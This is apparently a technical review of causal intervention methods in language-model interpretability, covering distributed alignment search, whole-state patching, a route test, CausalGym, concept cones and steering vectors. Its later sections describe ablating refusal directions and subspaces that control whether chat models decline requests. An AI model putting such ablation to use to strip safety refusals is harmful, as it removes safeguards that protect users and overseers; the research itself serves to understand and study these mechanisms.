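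The check still doesn't work in this network, because it also accepts the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The output depends on the hidden state through a single direction, so every candidate has the same connected part after rescaling. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction keeps 40% of its effect and the faithful one only 20%. The feed-forward block in GPT-2 can pass on up to 768 dimensions, so the check can distinguish between candidates there.

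Wu and colleagues also point out that inputs usually cause some variation that later layers ignore, and that a faithful representation may well include some of it. The check does not penalise a direction for this alone, because for a single pair of inputs, an interchange along Δ has exactly the same effect on the block's output as an interchange along the connected part of Δ. It detects a direction that relies on ignored variation to move the state along some other, connected direction.

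Their other main objection is that only 4.2% of answers changed. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these prompts right, and their own work on Alpaca often reached interchange accuracies around 85%, so they regard 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the position signal, and that three components that each removed half the margin would together change the answer. The low accuracy is a good reason not to claim that the block carries position information, and Makelov and colleagues reached the same conclusion. But it does not explain why one direction has a much larger effect than all the neurons together.

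The two groups disagree partly about the word "illusion". Both think such directions are common, and Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as evidence of latent causal structure. This seems a reasonable description of what the network *could* do after an intervention. A dormant direction may be good enough for someone who wants to steer a model, but it would mislead someone who wants to explain the model's ordinary answers.

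### Why training favours parts that exceed the whole

Even the accepted direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied how often this happens and how much of it comes from the training objective. They compared each trained direction with whole-state patching at the same place, which involves no training.

To first order, part of the state can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest has a negative effect. For example, if one direction has three times the whole effect, the rest must have minus twice the whole effect.

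The negative part doesn't have to be a separate mechanism that opposes the answer. In the three-coordinate network, the output responds along (0, 2, 1), while a change of input moves the state along (1, 0, 1). A direction halfway between the two has about 2.1 times the effect of the whole state. Replacing the state along that direction moves the second coordinate, which the input never changes, and replacing the rest of the state would move that coordinate back to zero. But the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect as the whole state, so comparing effect sizes doesn't reveal every dormant pathway.

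Suppose a direction is trained only to maximize the mean effect. To first order, the effect of any unit vector is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of M, the matrix that combines the gradients with the changes of state. The best direction is therefore the top eigenvector, which puts all the weight on the largest eigenvalue. At the median angle of 79.7°, its effect is about 3.3 times that of the whole state, by the formula ½(1 + 1/cos θ). The difference of means and the gradient direction only match the effect of the whole state.

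The cross-entropy loss of DAS similarly tends to reward subspaces that push the model further toward the desired answer than whole-state patching does. The loss reaches zero only when the patched model assigns the desired answer a probability of 1, which rarely happens after whole-state patching.

### Results just before the output

The cleanest test is at the last state before the output. Everything that affects the answer passes through this state, so replacing the whole state has the same effect as replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained rank-1 directions on this state for up to 90 tasks in each of 14 models, which ranged from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included grammar, sentiment, facts and names.

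In 1,124 of the 1,168 combinations of model and task, some direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state. DAS with cross-entropy found one in 1,096 of these. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. Training for ten passes over the data instead of one made little difference, so unfinished training does not explain the result.

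Nearly all the exceptions came from sentences whose base answer was "ever", which the models gave a probability of only 0.003 to 0.006. Making "ever" even less likely raises the score but barely lowers the cross-entropy loss, because the slope of the loss with respect to a wrong answer's logit equals that answer's probability.

Tanyel and Ayvaz checked whether a second feature was cancelling part of the whole-state effect. In six of the grammar tasks, the source sentence changes both the noun and its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". They built new pairs that change only the number. The excess remained in all 84 combinations of model and task, with medians of 1.20 to 2.14 times the whole-state effect, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

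The excess also remained on new inputs when the task stayed similar. On new templates for the names task with two names, the DAS effect exceeded the whole-state effect in all 13 models tested. This makes sense because held-out inputs reveal a direction that works only for particular words, but not one that pushes every input too far in the same way. When the grammatical construction changed, the median DAS effect fell to 0.45 times the whole-state effect, and the excess mostly disappeared because the direction no longer worked well.

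Higher ranks did not help either in tasks with two possible answers. All pairs in these tasks have nearly the same gradient direction, so M has only one large positive eigenvalue. At rank 64, DAS had 0.97 to 1.00 times its rank-1 effect in the typical task. On the names task with twenty names, different pairs need different directions. The median rank-1 effect there was about 0.15 to 0.23 of the whole-state effect, but at rank 16 DAS exceeded the whole-state effect in every model, by 13% to 60%. So a larger subspace can exceed the whole-state effect even when a rank-1 subspace falls below it.

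Even an interchange that replaced everything except one trained direction had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 1,129 of 1,149 cases. The omitted direction can have a negative effect, and leaving it out then raises the total.

### Aiming at a target instead

If the objective causes the excess, changing only the objective should remove it. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS from the same random directions with a different loss, the average of

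(eᵢ − Tᵢ)²

where eᵢ is the interchange's effect on pair i and Tᵢ is the effect of replacing the whole input. This loss penalises overshooting as much as falling short. The resulting effect was a median of 3.0% away from the whole-state effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also describe CDAS, an alternative that Bao and colleagues (2026) had already proposed. CDAS minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the patched model's probabilities for every possible next token and those from the source run. Raising the desired answer's probability above its source value increases this loss. In the same experiment, the typical effect was 0.91 to 1.06 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. Individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95, partly because the loss depends on the entire vocabulary, not just the two answers in the score.

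Minimizing a squared error can also give the wrong average when no direction fits every pair. Tanyel and Ayvaz construct two pairs for which a direction with the right average exists, but the loss is lowest at 0.71 times that average. With twenty names, rank-1 training missed the target by about 80% because no single direction could reach it.

One word's state at one layer usually carries only part of Tᵢ, the effect of replacing the whole input, so a loss with Tᵢ as its target trains a direction to produce a larger effect than that state contributes. Directions trained this way exceeded the effect of patching the whole state by a median of 0.09 T, where T is the mean effect of replacing the input. This was nearly as large as the excess of 0.11 T with cross-entropy.

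When Tanyel and Ayvaz aimed instead for the whole-state effect measured at each site, the trained effects stayed close to that target. This is good evidence that the objective controls the excess. But because the researcher supplies the target, the size of the trained effect is no longer independent evidence about the site. A target-aimed loss can help find a direction without inflating its effect, but measuring the site's contribution still requires whole-state patching.

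### Attention and the excess inside the network

Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped six models of up to 1 billion parameters, training a direction for each word or phrase at every second layer. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input could reach. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 T. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters gave similar results, but only on three tasks.

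A simpler comparison requires no training. Summed over the sites outside the names tasks, the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching, the mean gradient had 0.93 times, and the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. So the excess over whole-state patching depends on which direction one interchanges, and training is only one way to find a direction that produces it.

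Much of the excess inside the network involves attention. Consider a head at the last token that looks back at some earlier position, and let a be the gradient of its raw attention score with respect to the state at that position. To first order, whole-state patching changes the score by aᵀΔ, while an interchange along d changes it by (aᵀd)(dᵀΔ). The largest possible change along one direction is therefore

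½(aᵀΔ + ‖a‖‖Δ‖)

by the same argument as for the output score. Suppose the head gives the position a weight of 0.01, a is at right angles to Δ, and their lengths multiply to 12. Whole-state patching then leaves the weight at 0.01. The best direction raises the score by 6, and if the other scores stay the same, the weight jumps to about 0.80. The head now copies much more information from a position that it would otherwise have almost ignored.

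To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the interchanges while holding all later attention weights at their values from the base run. Across all sites, this removed 58% of the summed excess. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its summed effect, so fixing the attention weights had not simply disabled the network. In one movie review, fixing them reduced the effect of the DAS direction at the verb in layer 10 from 0.86 T to 0.09 T. No attention follows the last state before the output, so the excess there has to come from the geometry of d.

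An interchange of this kind makes the change (dᵀΔ)d, which is never longer than Δ, so checking the length of the edit would not detect it.

### The route test

At 4,300 sites, DAS had an effect although whole-state patching had no significant positive one. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these sites *off-route*, and they identify them with the following test:

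1. Interchange along the chosen direction on the test pairs and record the mean effect e.
2. On the training pairs, patch the site's whole state alone. Then patch it together with each other word or phrase in the same layer, and subtract the effect of patching that other part alone.
3. Keep the arrangement in which the site contributes most, and measure that contribution again on the test pairs. Call it G*.
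4. Repeat the interchange along the direction with all later attention weights fixed at their base values.
5. Resample the test pairs many times to obtain 95% intervals for e, G*, their difference and their ratio.
6. If the interval for G* is above zero, report e/G*. The direction has an excess if the interval for this ratio is above 1.
7. Otherwise, the site is off-route for this direction if the intervals for e and e − G* are both above zero. If they are not, the test provides no evidence that the network uses the site.

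Step 2 made little difference in practice, since DAS was still significantly above G* at 15,998 sites. The step matters in principle because a site may contribute little alone but more once another word has changed too.

The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, in multiples of T. The first five rows come from the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The last row comes from the sentence "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very".

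| Site | DAS effect | G* | DAS effect, attention fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 | below G* |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 | close to G* |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 | excess, mostly through attention |
| last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | excess, not through attention |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 | off-route, mostly through attention |
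| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 | off-route, little through attention |

The test can show that an effect is larger than the site's own contribution. A ratio below 1 means only that the test didn't detect this kind of inflation, so the direction could still be wrong.

### A second look at CausalGym

CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), uses 29 grammatical tasks to rank methods for choosing a direction. DAS ranked first, and its published scores were typically 2.1 to 3.1 times those of whole-state patching, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz found two separate reasons to reconsider the ranking.

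One is a bug in the released code, which swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences. On 19 of the tasks these positions sometimes differ, so the code patches the wrong token. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed the bug and reran five small models on those tasks, the score for the difference of means rose from 0.58–0.78 to 0.96–0.98 times the whole-state score. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times the whole-state score, so the bug explains much of the poor performance of the difference of means but not the lead of DAS over the whole state.

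The other reason is that, at the sites where DAS did best, its excess over G* was about as large as its entire lead over whole-state patching, so DAS had not found better sites than whole-state patching had. CausalGym also reports a score that subtracts the result of a control task with arbitrary labels. On the median task, DAS beat whole-state patching on this score at only two of the nine model sizes, both very small.

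The evidence better supported the benchmark's account of how information moves through the network. In one task, the first word, "No" or "The", determines whether a later word should be "any" or "some". CausalGym had concluded that the information moves from the first word through "that" and the auxiliary verb to the main verb. Whole-state patching in Pythia-1b confirmed this path. But in layers 6 to 8, DAS still had an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 T at the first word, where whole-state patching had at most 0.06 T. Almost all of the DAS effect disappeared with attention fixed.

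A published score above 100% may reflect random variation rather than inflation. Tigges and colleagues reported 109.8% for a DAS sentiment direction in pythia-1.4b. The rerun gave 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%.

Benchmarks that count correct answers may not show when a direction has a larger effect than whole-state patching. If whole-state patching already changes every answer, a direction with twice the effect gets the same score. Even so, DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in about half of the cases where its effect was larger at the last state.

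### How far these results go

The results before the output are convincing because the reference value is exact and changing only the loss removes most of the excess. The theory is weaker inside the network. At 4,894 sites, at least one DAS run exceeded the maximum that M predicts, mostly through attention. The predicted and measured excess had an average rank correlation of 0.62, and the attention formula was no better than simpler measures at predicting where attention would matter. The route test does not depend on these predictions, because it compares measured effects.

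The study is a preprint from one team. It covers base models without instruction tuning, and inside the network it tests only rank-1 directions. Its interchanges replace the last token of a word or phrase, and G* includes at most one other part of the sentence, so the route test could miss a contribution that depends on several parts together. The measurements do not cover steering or ablation, so the factor of 3.3 may not apply to them.

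An effect larger than the whole state's does not prove that a direction is wrong, because a site can contain both a real signal and another that opposes it. If sentiment contributes 1.5 to the answer and a separate feature contributes −0.5, patching the whole state has an effect of 1. Patching a direction that isolates sentiment perfectly has an effect of 1.5, which would count as inflated. The size of the effect alone is no evidence that the direction is right, however. The grammar experiment makes an opposing feature an unlikely explanation for those tasks, but it cannot rule it out everywhere.

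### Different explanations of the same interventions

Many different directions can produce an effect of exactly the right size. In a state with 896 numbers, the unit vectors form an 895-dimensional surface. Requiring the first-order effect dᵀMd to equal a target between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M removes one dimension, leaving an 894-dimensional family of solutions. The loss on individual pairs narrows this family, but pairs that all change the state in nearly the same way add few new constraints.

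The three-coordinate network shows that the problem can remain with a complete description of the network. Replace its coordinate axes with these three unit vectors:

- (1, 1, 0)/√2
- (1, −1, 2)/√6
- (−1, 1, 1)/√3

Only the first direction both varies with the input and affects the output. The second is disconnected and the third is dormant. The original third coordinate, which looked faithful, is now a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation can exchange these roles, so the distinction in their small example is artificial.

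Wu and colleagues describe the ambiguity as a case where several abstractions are valid. For example, the computation x − x + x copies its input, and the copying can be attributed to either of the two positive terms. Interventions on a variable called "the input" would support both accounts.

A transformer's division into components gives some reason to prefer one account. Makelov and colleagues argue that a rotation like the one above would have to mix a feed-forward block's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the computation. Researchers can also check which components write to a direction and which later components respond to it. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction had both kinds of support, but the feed-forward direction did not.

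The ambiguity gets worse if the search is not limited to linear subspaces. Causal abstraction is the theory that treats successful interchanges as evidence that a network implements a given algorithm. Sutter and colleagues (2025), as Tanyel and Ayvaz report, show that it becomes vacuous if the map from network states to the algorithm's variables is unconstrained. If every input produces a different state, a sufficiently flexible map can compute the variables of almost any algorithm from that state, even if the network never computes them, and can select a replacement state that produces the required answer. A perfect interchange score would then mostly reflect the computation in the map.

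Restricting the map to a rotation and a small subspace rules out most of these solutions, but the remaining freedom in choosing the subspace still produces inflated effects. Sutter and colleagues also noticed that linear maps sometimes gave higher interchange accuracy than the network's own task accuracy, and suggested that such a map may partly learn the task itself.

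## How many dimensions should an intervention have?

Some effects appear only when an intervention covers several dimensions at once. For example, suppose the score is F = min(1, h₁² + h₂²) and two inputs have states (2, 2) and (2, −2). The sum h₁² + h₂² is 8 for both inputs, well above the cap of 1, so F is 1 for each.

| What the ablation removes | Fall in F at (2, 2) | Fall in F at (2, −2) | Mean fall |
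|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the component along (1, 1)/√2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| the component along (1, −1)/√2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| both dimensions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing one coordinate leaves the other at 2 or −2, which is enough to keep the score at 1. Removing a diagonal direction reduces one state to zero and leaves the other state unchanged. No single direction can lower the score for both states, because the squared lengths of the two remainders always add up to 8, and the score falls only where the squared length drops below 1.

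The gradient is zero at both states, so it gives every subspace the same score. A rank-1 search by measured effect can also get stuck. Ablating a direction more than about 21° from both diagonals has no effect, and a search that starts at any of these directions, which make up 54% of the total, has no slope to follow. Averaging the gradient along the path from each state to zero works better. It correctly predicts a mean fall of 1 for both dimensions together. For every single direction it predicts 0.5, which is correct for the diagonals but not for h₁ or h₂.

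Extra dimensions don't help steering in the same way. If the strengths α₁, …, αₖ are the same for every input, adding α₁d₁ + … + αₖdₖ amounts to adding one vector. The two states here are 4 apart and the score falls only within distance 1 of the origin, so no fixed vector can lower it for both. To lower both, steering would need strengths that depend on the input, as in LoReFT, whereas the changes made by ablation and interchange already depend on the state.

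### What a higher rank costs

To first order, interchanging the top k eigenvectors of M changes the score by λ₁ + … + λₖ, so each new dimension adds at most as much as the one before it. Its side effects need not shrink at the same rate. Suppose the eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0.2, and interchanging each eigenvector also changes an unrelated score by 0.5. The ratio of intended effect to side effect is then 6 at rank 1, 4 at rank 2 and 2.8 at rank 3. Adding dimensions also means fitting more parameters, since a rank-k subspace of a D-dimensional state has k(D − k) free parameters. For D = 896, that is 895 at rank 1 and 1,788 at rank 2.

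*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* measured this trade-off in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers built one subspace for each of five categories of request that developers train chat models to decline. They ablated each subspace at the eighth-to-last layer and measured how much the margin between the labels REFUSE and COMPLY changed for that category and for the other four. The table gives the mean absolute changes.

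| Rank | Effect on the same category | Effect on other categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

The second dimension doubled the intended effect and tripled the side effect. The third added only side effects. The researchers chose rank 2 as a compromise, although rank 1 was the most selective.

As a control, ablating random rank-2 subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times smaller than ablating the fitted ones, depending on the model, so the damage depends on which two dimensions are removed. Removing only a fraction of the component reduced the intended effect and the side effects together, so it did not make the intervention selective.

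However, the test covers only one model and one layer, without error estimates. The "side effects" are changes in closely related behaviour, measured with the same two labels, so the study doesn't show how rank affects unrelated abilities. The absolute values also don't show that removing a category's own subspace made refusal more likely in some cases and less likely in others.

The researchers' choice of subspaces may have made rank 1 look weak. They used the leading principal components of centred state differences, which can miss the shift that all pairs share. The second component added slightly more than the first (2.2 compared with 2.1). To first order, that could not happen if the components were the top eigenvectors of a matrix of effects.

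The number of dimensions that a search by measured effect needs depends on the task, as the DAS results with two possible answers and with twenty names showed. Boundless DAS learns this number during training.

### Cones of directions

Some researchers count dimensions in another way. They look for a large family of directions, each of which changes the behaviour when used alone. A *concept cone* is the set of all combinations

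s₁b₁ + … + sₖbₖ, with every sᵢ ≥ 0 and not all of them zero

where b₁, …, bₖ are orthonormal vectors. The strengths can't be negative because −bᵢ would push the behaviour the other way.

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for cones that control whether a model accepts simple factual statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The three terms of their loss specify that adding a direction should make the model answer "Yes" to false statements, ablating it should make the model answer "No" to true ones, and neither should change the model's responses to ordinary instructions. To test a cone, they drew 64 random directions from it, ablated each one separately and counted how many correct answers flipped. The table gives the average percentage.

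| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

One direction already flips nearly every answer, and no larger cone has a higher average, so the results don't support Yu and colleagues' claim that more dimensions generally improve the intervention. The table shows that in the three larger models a wide range of directions works almost equally well. The low value for two dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B is probably due to a failed search, because a four-dimensional cone that averages 78.9% contains two-dimensional cones that do about as well.

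Yu and colleagues also compared the cones with the difference of means. In Gemma-2-9B, the first basis vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with it, depending on the size of the cone, and all the others had similarities of around 10⁻⁹. They conclude that the remaining vectors capture additional structure. But two random vectors with a few thousand entries typically have a similarity of around 0.015. Similarities of 10⁻⁹ are zero up to rounding error, and almost certainly come from the way the program built or rotated the basis rather than from the model. The similarity of 0.23 means that the span of the five-dimensional cone contains only about 5% of the squared length of the difference of means, although both flip nearly all the answers.

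Side effects were small, with an average KL divergence between 0.026 and 0.045 on 200 ordinary instructions, partly because Yu and colleagues discarded any cone with a basis vector whose divergence exceeded 0.1. They found no meaningful cone for sentiment on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and no direction that worked for toxicity.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, a study of the directions that determine whether a chat model declines a request. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As the dimension grew, the weakest directions in a cone became much weaker, especially in small models. They suggest that larger models have room for more orthogonal directions, but room alone seems unlikely to be the limit, since even their smallest Qwen model has 1,536 numbers per state.

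They also found that ablating the difference of means lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by an average of 5.6 percentage points across seven models, while ablating a single trained direction lowered it by 3.1 points. The training loss penalised changes to ordinary responses, which the difference of means can't take into account, so the result shows the value of that penalty as much as of training.

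### Why a cone does not count mechanisms

A network that depends on a single direction can still have a cone of several dimensions. For one input, the first-order effects of ablation have one positive eigenvalue λ₁, at most one negative eigenvalue, and zeros everywhere else. We can choose five orthonormal vectors that each have a cosine similarity of 1/√5 (about 0.45) with the top eigenvector d*, and build the rest of each vector from directions with no effect. Ablating any one of the five has an effect of λ₁/5. Directions nearer the middle of the cone are closer to d* and have effects of up to λ₁. If an effect of λ₁/5 is enough to flip the answer, ablating any direction in the cone flips it.

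In this construction the weakest directions are at the edges of the cone, and their effect falls as 1/k. This fits the report by Wollschläger and colleagues that cones fail first at their basis vectors and that the worst directions weaken as the dimension grows. Other structures could produce the same pattern. Still, a cone alone is weak evidence that a model uses several dimensions, because the cone's size may mainly reflect how much stronger the best direction is than it needs to be.

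Wollschläger and colleagues recognised that orthogonal directions need not be separate mechanisms. Suppose the state is (2, 1) and a later layer adds the first coordinate to the second, giving (2, 3). If we ablate the first coordinate before that layer, the result is (0, 1). Removing one direction has lowered the later value along the other from 3 to 1, even though the two are orthogonal. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction with a trained direction and the difference of means.

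They therefore proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one does not change the state's cosine similarity with the other at any layer. When they added this condition to the loss as a penalty, they still found several directions that affected refusal, though each new one was weaker. The effects accumulated when they ablated several of these directions together, whereas combining difference-of-means directions from different layers did not help.

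This is better evidence for separate mechanisms than a cone is, but it isn't conclusive. In the construction with d*, the five vectors' effects also add up, because ablating all five removes d* completely. The condition concerns only how strongly the state expresses each direction, so two directions could leave each other unchanged and still feed the same computation just before the output.

### The steering dimension of refusal

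Wang and colleagues look for the smallest subspace that controls a behaviour. They call a behaviour *t-dimensionally steerable* if both steering and ablation become more effective as the subspace's rank rises to t and then level off. A response counts as a success only if it is also coherent, so an intervention can't score well by making the model produce gibberish.

In tests of ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one dimension was enough for refusal that results from safety training. Even five were too few for refusal in general contexts, where a model declines harmless requests because it has been instructed to refuse everything. Ablating this general refusal had little effect in Llama at any rank. It did change Qwen's behaviour, but at ranks 3 and 5 it also made the responses less coherent. The subspace for safety-related refusal had little effect on general refusal, so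 the same behaviour can depend on different parts of the model's internal state.

The finding that one dimension is enough for safety-related refusal is compatible with the five-dimensional cones, because Wang and colleagues looked for the smallest subspace that works, while Wollschläger and colleagues looked for the largest set of directions that each work alone. Wang and colleagues also found that different ways of building the subspace produced different directions that gave similar control.

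Their negative result is less certain than the positive one. They built each subspace from 200 pairs of states, using cluster averages, principal components or an uncentred decomposition. All three methods use only the states, so a search by measured effect might still find a subspace of five or fewer dimensions that works. They also applied ablation only in the middle third of the layers by default. Their test of the steering half of the definition is limited too, because they chose one set of strengths and used it for all test prompts. A five-dimensional subspace therefore offers more vectors to choose from, but the intervention still adds a single vector.

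Wang and colleagues report that cluster averages and the uncentred decomposition effectively controlled safety-related refusal in Llama. They do not list principal components, the only centred method, among those that worked, which gives some support to the suspicion about centring.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors for one behaviour

The largest count of this kind comes from a blog post, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024). The author started with a MELBO vector that made a small Qwen model respond with code when added at layer 8. The author then trained more vectors, one at a time, to produce the same average state at layer 16, keeping each at right angles to all earlier ones. The model's states have 2,048 dimensions, so there can be at most 2,048 such vectors. The search produced 1,558 before the new vectors shrank towards zero. The first 700 or so gave almost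 the same next-token probabilities on the test prompt as the original vector, and most vectors into the 800s still produced code.

Many orthogonal vectors can change a score that depends on only one direction, so finding 800 of them does not imply that the model represents code in 800 dimensions. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal and each raises the score h₁ + h₂ by 1, but that score depends on the state only through the direction (1, 1)/√2. In general, if the score has gradient w, any long enough vector that is not orthogonal to w will change it. One can find as many mutually orthogonal vectors of this kind as the state has dimensions. But if n orthogonal vectors of equal length all have the same effect, each must be at least √n times as long as a vector along w with that effect. For 800 vectors, that is a factor of about 28.

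The new vectors were indeed much longer than the original, and those the author scaled down to its length no longer produced code. But this linear account can't be the whole explanation, because it implies that averaging several vectors with the same effect gives a vector that also has that effect. In fact, averaging the first two gave mixed results, and averaging the first three or the first 20 produced no code. The vectors must therefore work at least partly through the model's nonlinear response to very large changes.

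The author considers two explanations. The model may store common features redundantly, so that it can combine each with many others. Or the vectors may push the state far outside its normal range, into regions where the search can find almost any output. The vectors' lengths favour the second explanation, but the loss did not penalise length, so shorter vectors may exist. The same procedure found far fewer close matches for two rarer behaviours, which favours redundancy. To help decide between them, the author suggests letting the model write code without any intervention and checking whether its states have large components along the new vectors. Until someone does this, the count is better evidence of how many ways there are to *cause* code than of how the model normally produces it.

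### When the direction rotates with the context

A single vector is a poor summary when the right direction depends on the input. Suppose a concept shifts the state along one direction for half of all questions and along another, 60° away, for the rest. The mean of the two directions has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with each, which is a tolerable compromise. If the angle is 120°, the similarity falls to 0.50, and if the directions are opposite, the mean is zero.

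Robertson and colleagues measured this rotation for their 20 concepts, such as humour and flattery. The 500 state differences for each concept came from five pairs of contrasting instructions and 100 questions, and the researchers rescaled each difference to unit length. They then computed

G = γ / A

where A is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of differences, and γ is the average between differences that share a question. They call G *concept granularity*. In the example, with perfect agreement within each question, γ is 1. A is about 0.75 for an angle of 60° and 0.25 for 120°, so G is 1.3 and 4.

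Concepts with a higher G tended to have a lower best steering result, with a correlation of −0.46 across 60 combinations of concept and model. (The correlation is labelled Pearson in the abstract and Spearman in the text.) The steering result is the average of two grades, one for how clearly the response shows the concept and one for coherence. G accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in this result, so a high G suggests that steering may work poorly but doesn't reliably predict it. G also doesn't measure rotation alone. On Gemma-3-27B, its average over layers ranged from 0.73 to 1.18, and a value below 1 means that changing the instruction on the same question altered the direction more than a typical comparison did.

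In a separate analysis of variance, the question accounted on average for 42% of the variation in direction, the wording of the instructions for 16%, and particular combinations of the two for the remaining 42%. Better instructions could therefore remove only a small part of the disagreement.

Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single direction often exists even for difficult concepts, and that the main problem is how much searching it takes to find the right layer and strength. Concepts with a higher G took longer to search (r = 0.44), but their best results were also lower, which suggests that the single vector is itself a limitation for some concepts. The searches stopped after 50 trials, so longer ones might narrow the gap.

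Adding the direction of greatest disagreement to the intervention would not necessarily help. When Robertson and colleagues replaced the mean difference with the main axis along which the average direction varied between questions, the steering result for eight concepts fell by 18.8 points. That axis was almost at right angles to the mean, so it captured how the contexts differ but little of what they share. A concept whose direction changes with context probably needs a different vector for each kind of context, or an ablation that covers all of them.

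### Close eigenvalues and unstable subspaces

Whatever matrix a researcher decomposes, the data determine it only approximately. Small errors can rotate its eigenvectors a long way if two eigenvalues are close. Suppose the true matrix has eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂ along the two coordinate axes, and sampling error adds ε to both off-diagonal entries. The top eigenvector then rotates by an angle θ, with

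tan 2θ = 2ε / (λ₁ − λ₂)

An error of ε = 0.1 rotates the top eigenvector by 3° when the eigenvalues are 3 and 1, but by 32° when they are 3 and 2.9. If the eigenvalues are equal, any error rotates it by 45°.

The plane that contains both eigenvectors does not move in this example. More generally, a rank-k subspace is stable when the gap between λₖ and λₖ₊₁ is large compared with the error, even if the eigenvalues within the subspace are so close together that the individual eigenvectors are arbitrary.

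Principal angles make this visible. To compare two fitted subspaces with orthonormal columns P and Q, compute the small k × k matrix PᵀQ and take its singular values, which are the cosines of the k principal angles. A researcher can draw a new sample from the data with replacement, refit the subspace, and repeat. With a modest amount of sampling error, the angles between refits would look roughly like this:

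| Leading eigenvalues | Angle at rank 1 | Angles at rank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0.1 | small | both small |
| 3, 2.9, 0.1 | large | both small |
| 3, 1, 0.95 | small | one small, one large |

The second row supports using two dimensions instead of one, while the third supports stopping at one. The average squared cosine, which equals the overlap tr(PPᵀQQᵀ)/k, loses this detail. An overlap of 0.5 at rank 2 can mean that one direction is shared and the other is orthogonal, or that both directions are 45° off.

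*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* reports that the leading eigenvalues for its refusal categories were close together after it removed the directions most closely tied to the decision to refuse or comply. It gives this as a reason to avoid rank 1. When the researchers refitted the rank-2 subspaces on resampled data, the mean overlap was 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B. They call the subspaces highly reproducible because random subspaces overlap by only about 0.0005.

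Exceeding chance is only weak evidence of reproducibility, though. If both angles were equal, these overlaps would correspond to 34°, 51° and 55°. In Gemma and Mistral the average overlap is below 0.5, so typically neither of the two dimensions was fully reproducible. Each category had only about 60 training pairs, and a resample of 60 contains about 38 different ones, so more data might help. The refits also repeated the removal of the decision directions, which may have added some variation.

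An unstable subspace can still have a stable effect. If the top eigenvalues of M are 3 and 2.9, every direction in their plane has a first-order effect between 2.9 and 3, so the size of the effect barely changes if different data yield a different direction in that plane. The interpretation of what the direction represents may still change a great deal. Similar eigenvalues don't guarantee similar effects for principal components, because those eigenvalues measure variance.

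## Which approach does better on the same task?

Few experiments compare a gradient criterion with effect-maximising selection on the same model and data. The closest compares two methods for finding a steering vector that, when added at one layer, has a large effect on a later layer. One takes the top singular vectors of the Jacobian between the two layers, which are optimal when the added vector is very small. The other, MELBO, optimises a vector of fixed length.

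### Jacobian singular vectors and MELBO

Ayyub and Strand tested singular vectors and MELBO on Qwen3-14B, using seven sets of questions that Anthropic wrote to test models for risky tendencies. They also ran contrastive activation addition (CAA), which steers with a difference of means. The singular vectors did about as well as MELBO when scored by the difference between two answers' logits, but MELBO had a modest advantage when the model wrote out its answers and another model judged them. Both methods steered more strongly than CAA, and their vectors transferred better between question sets.

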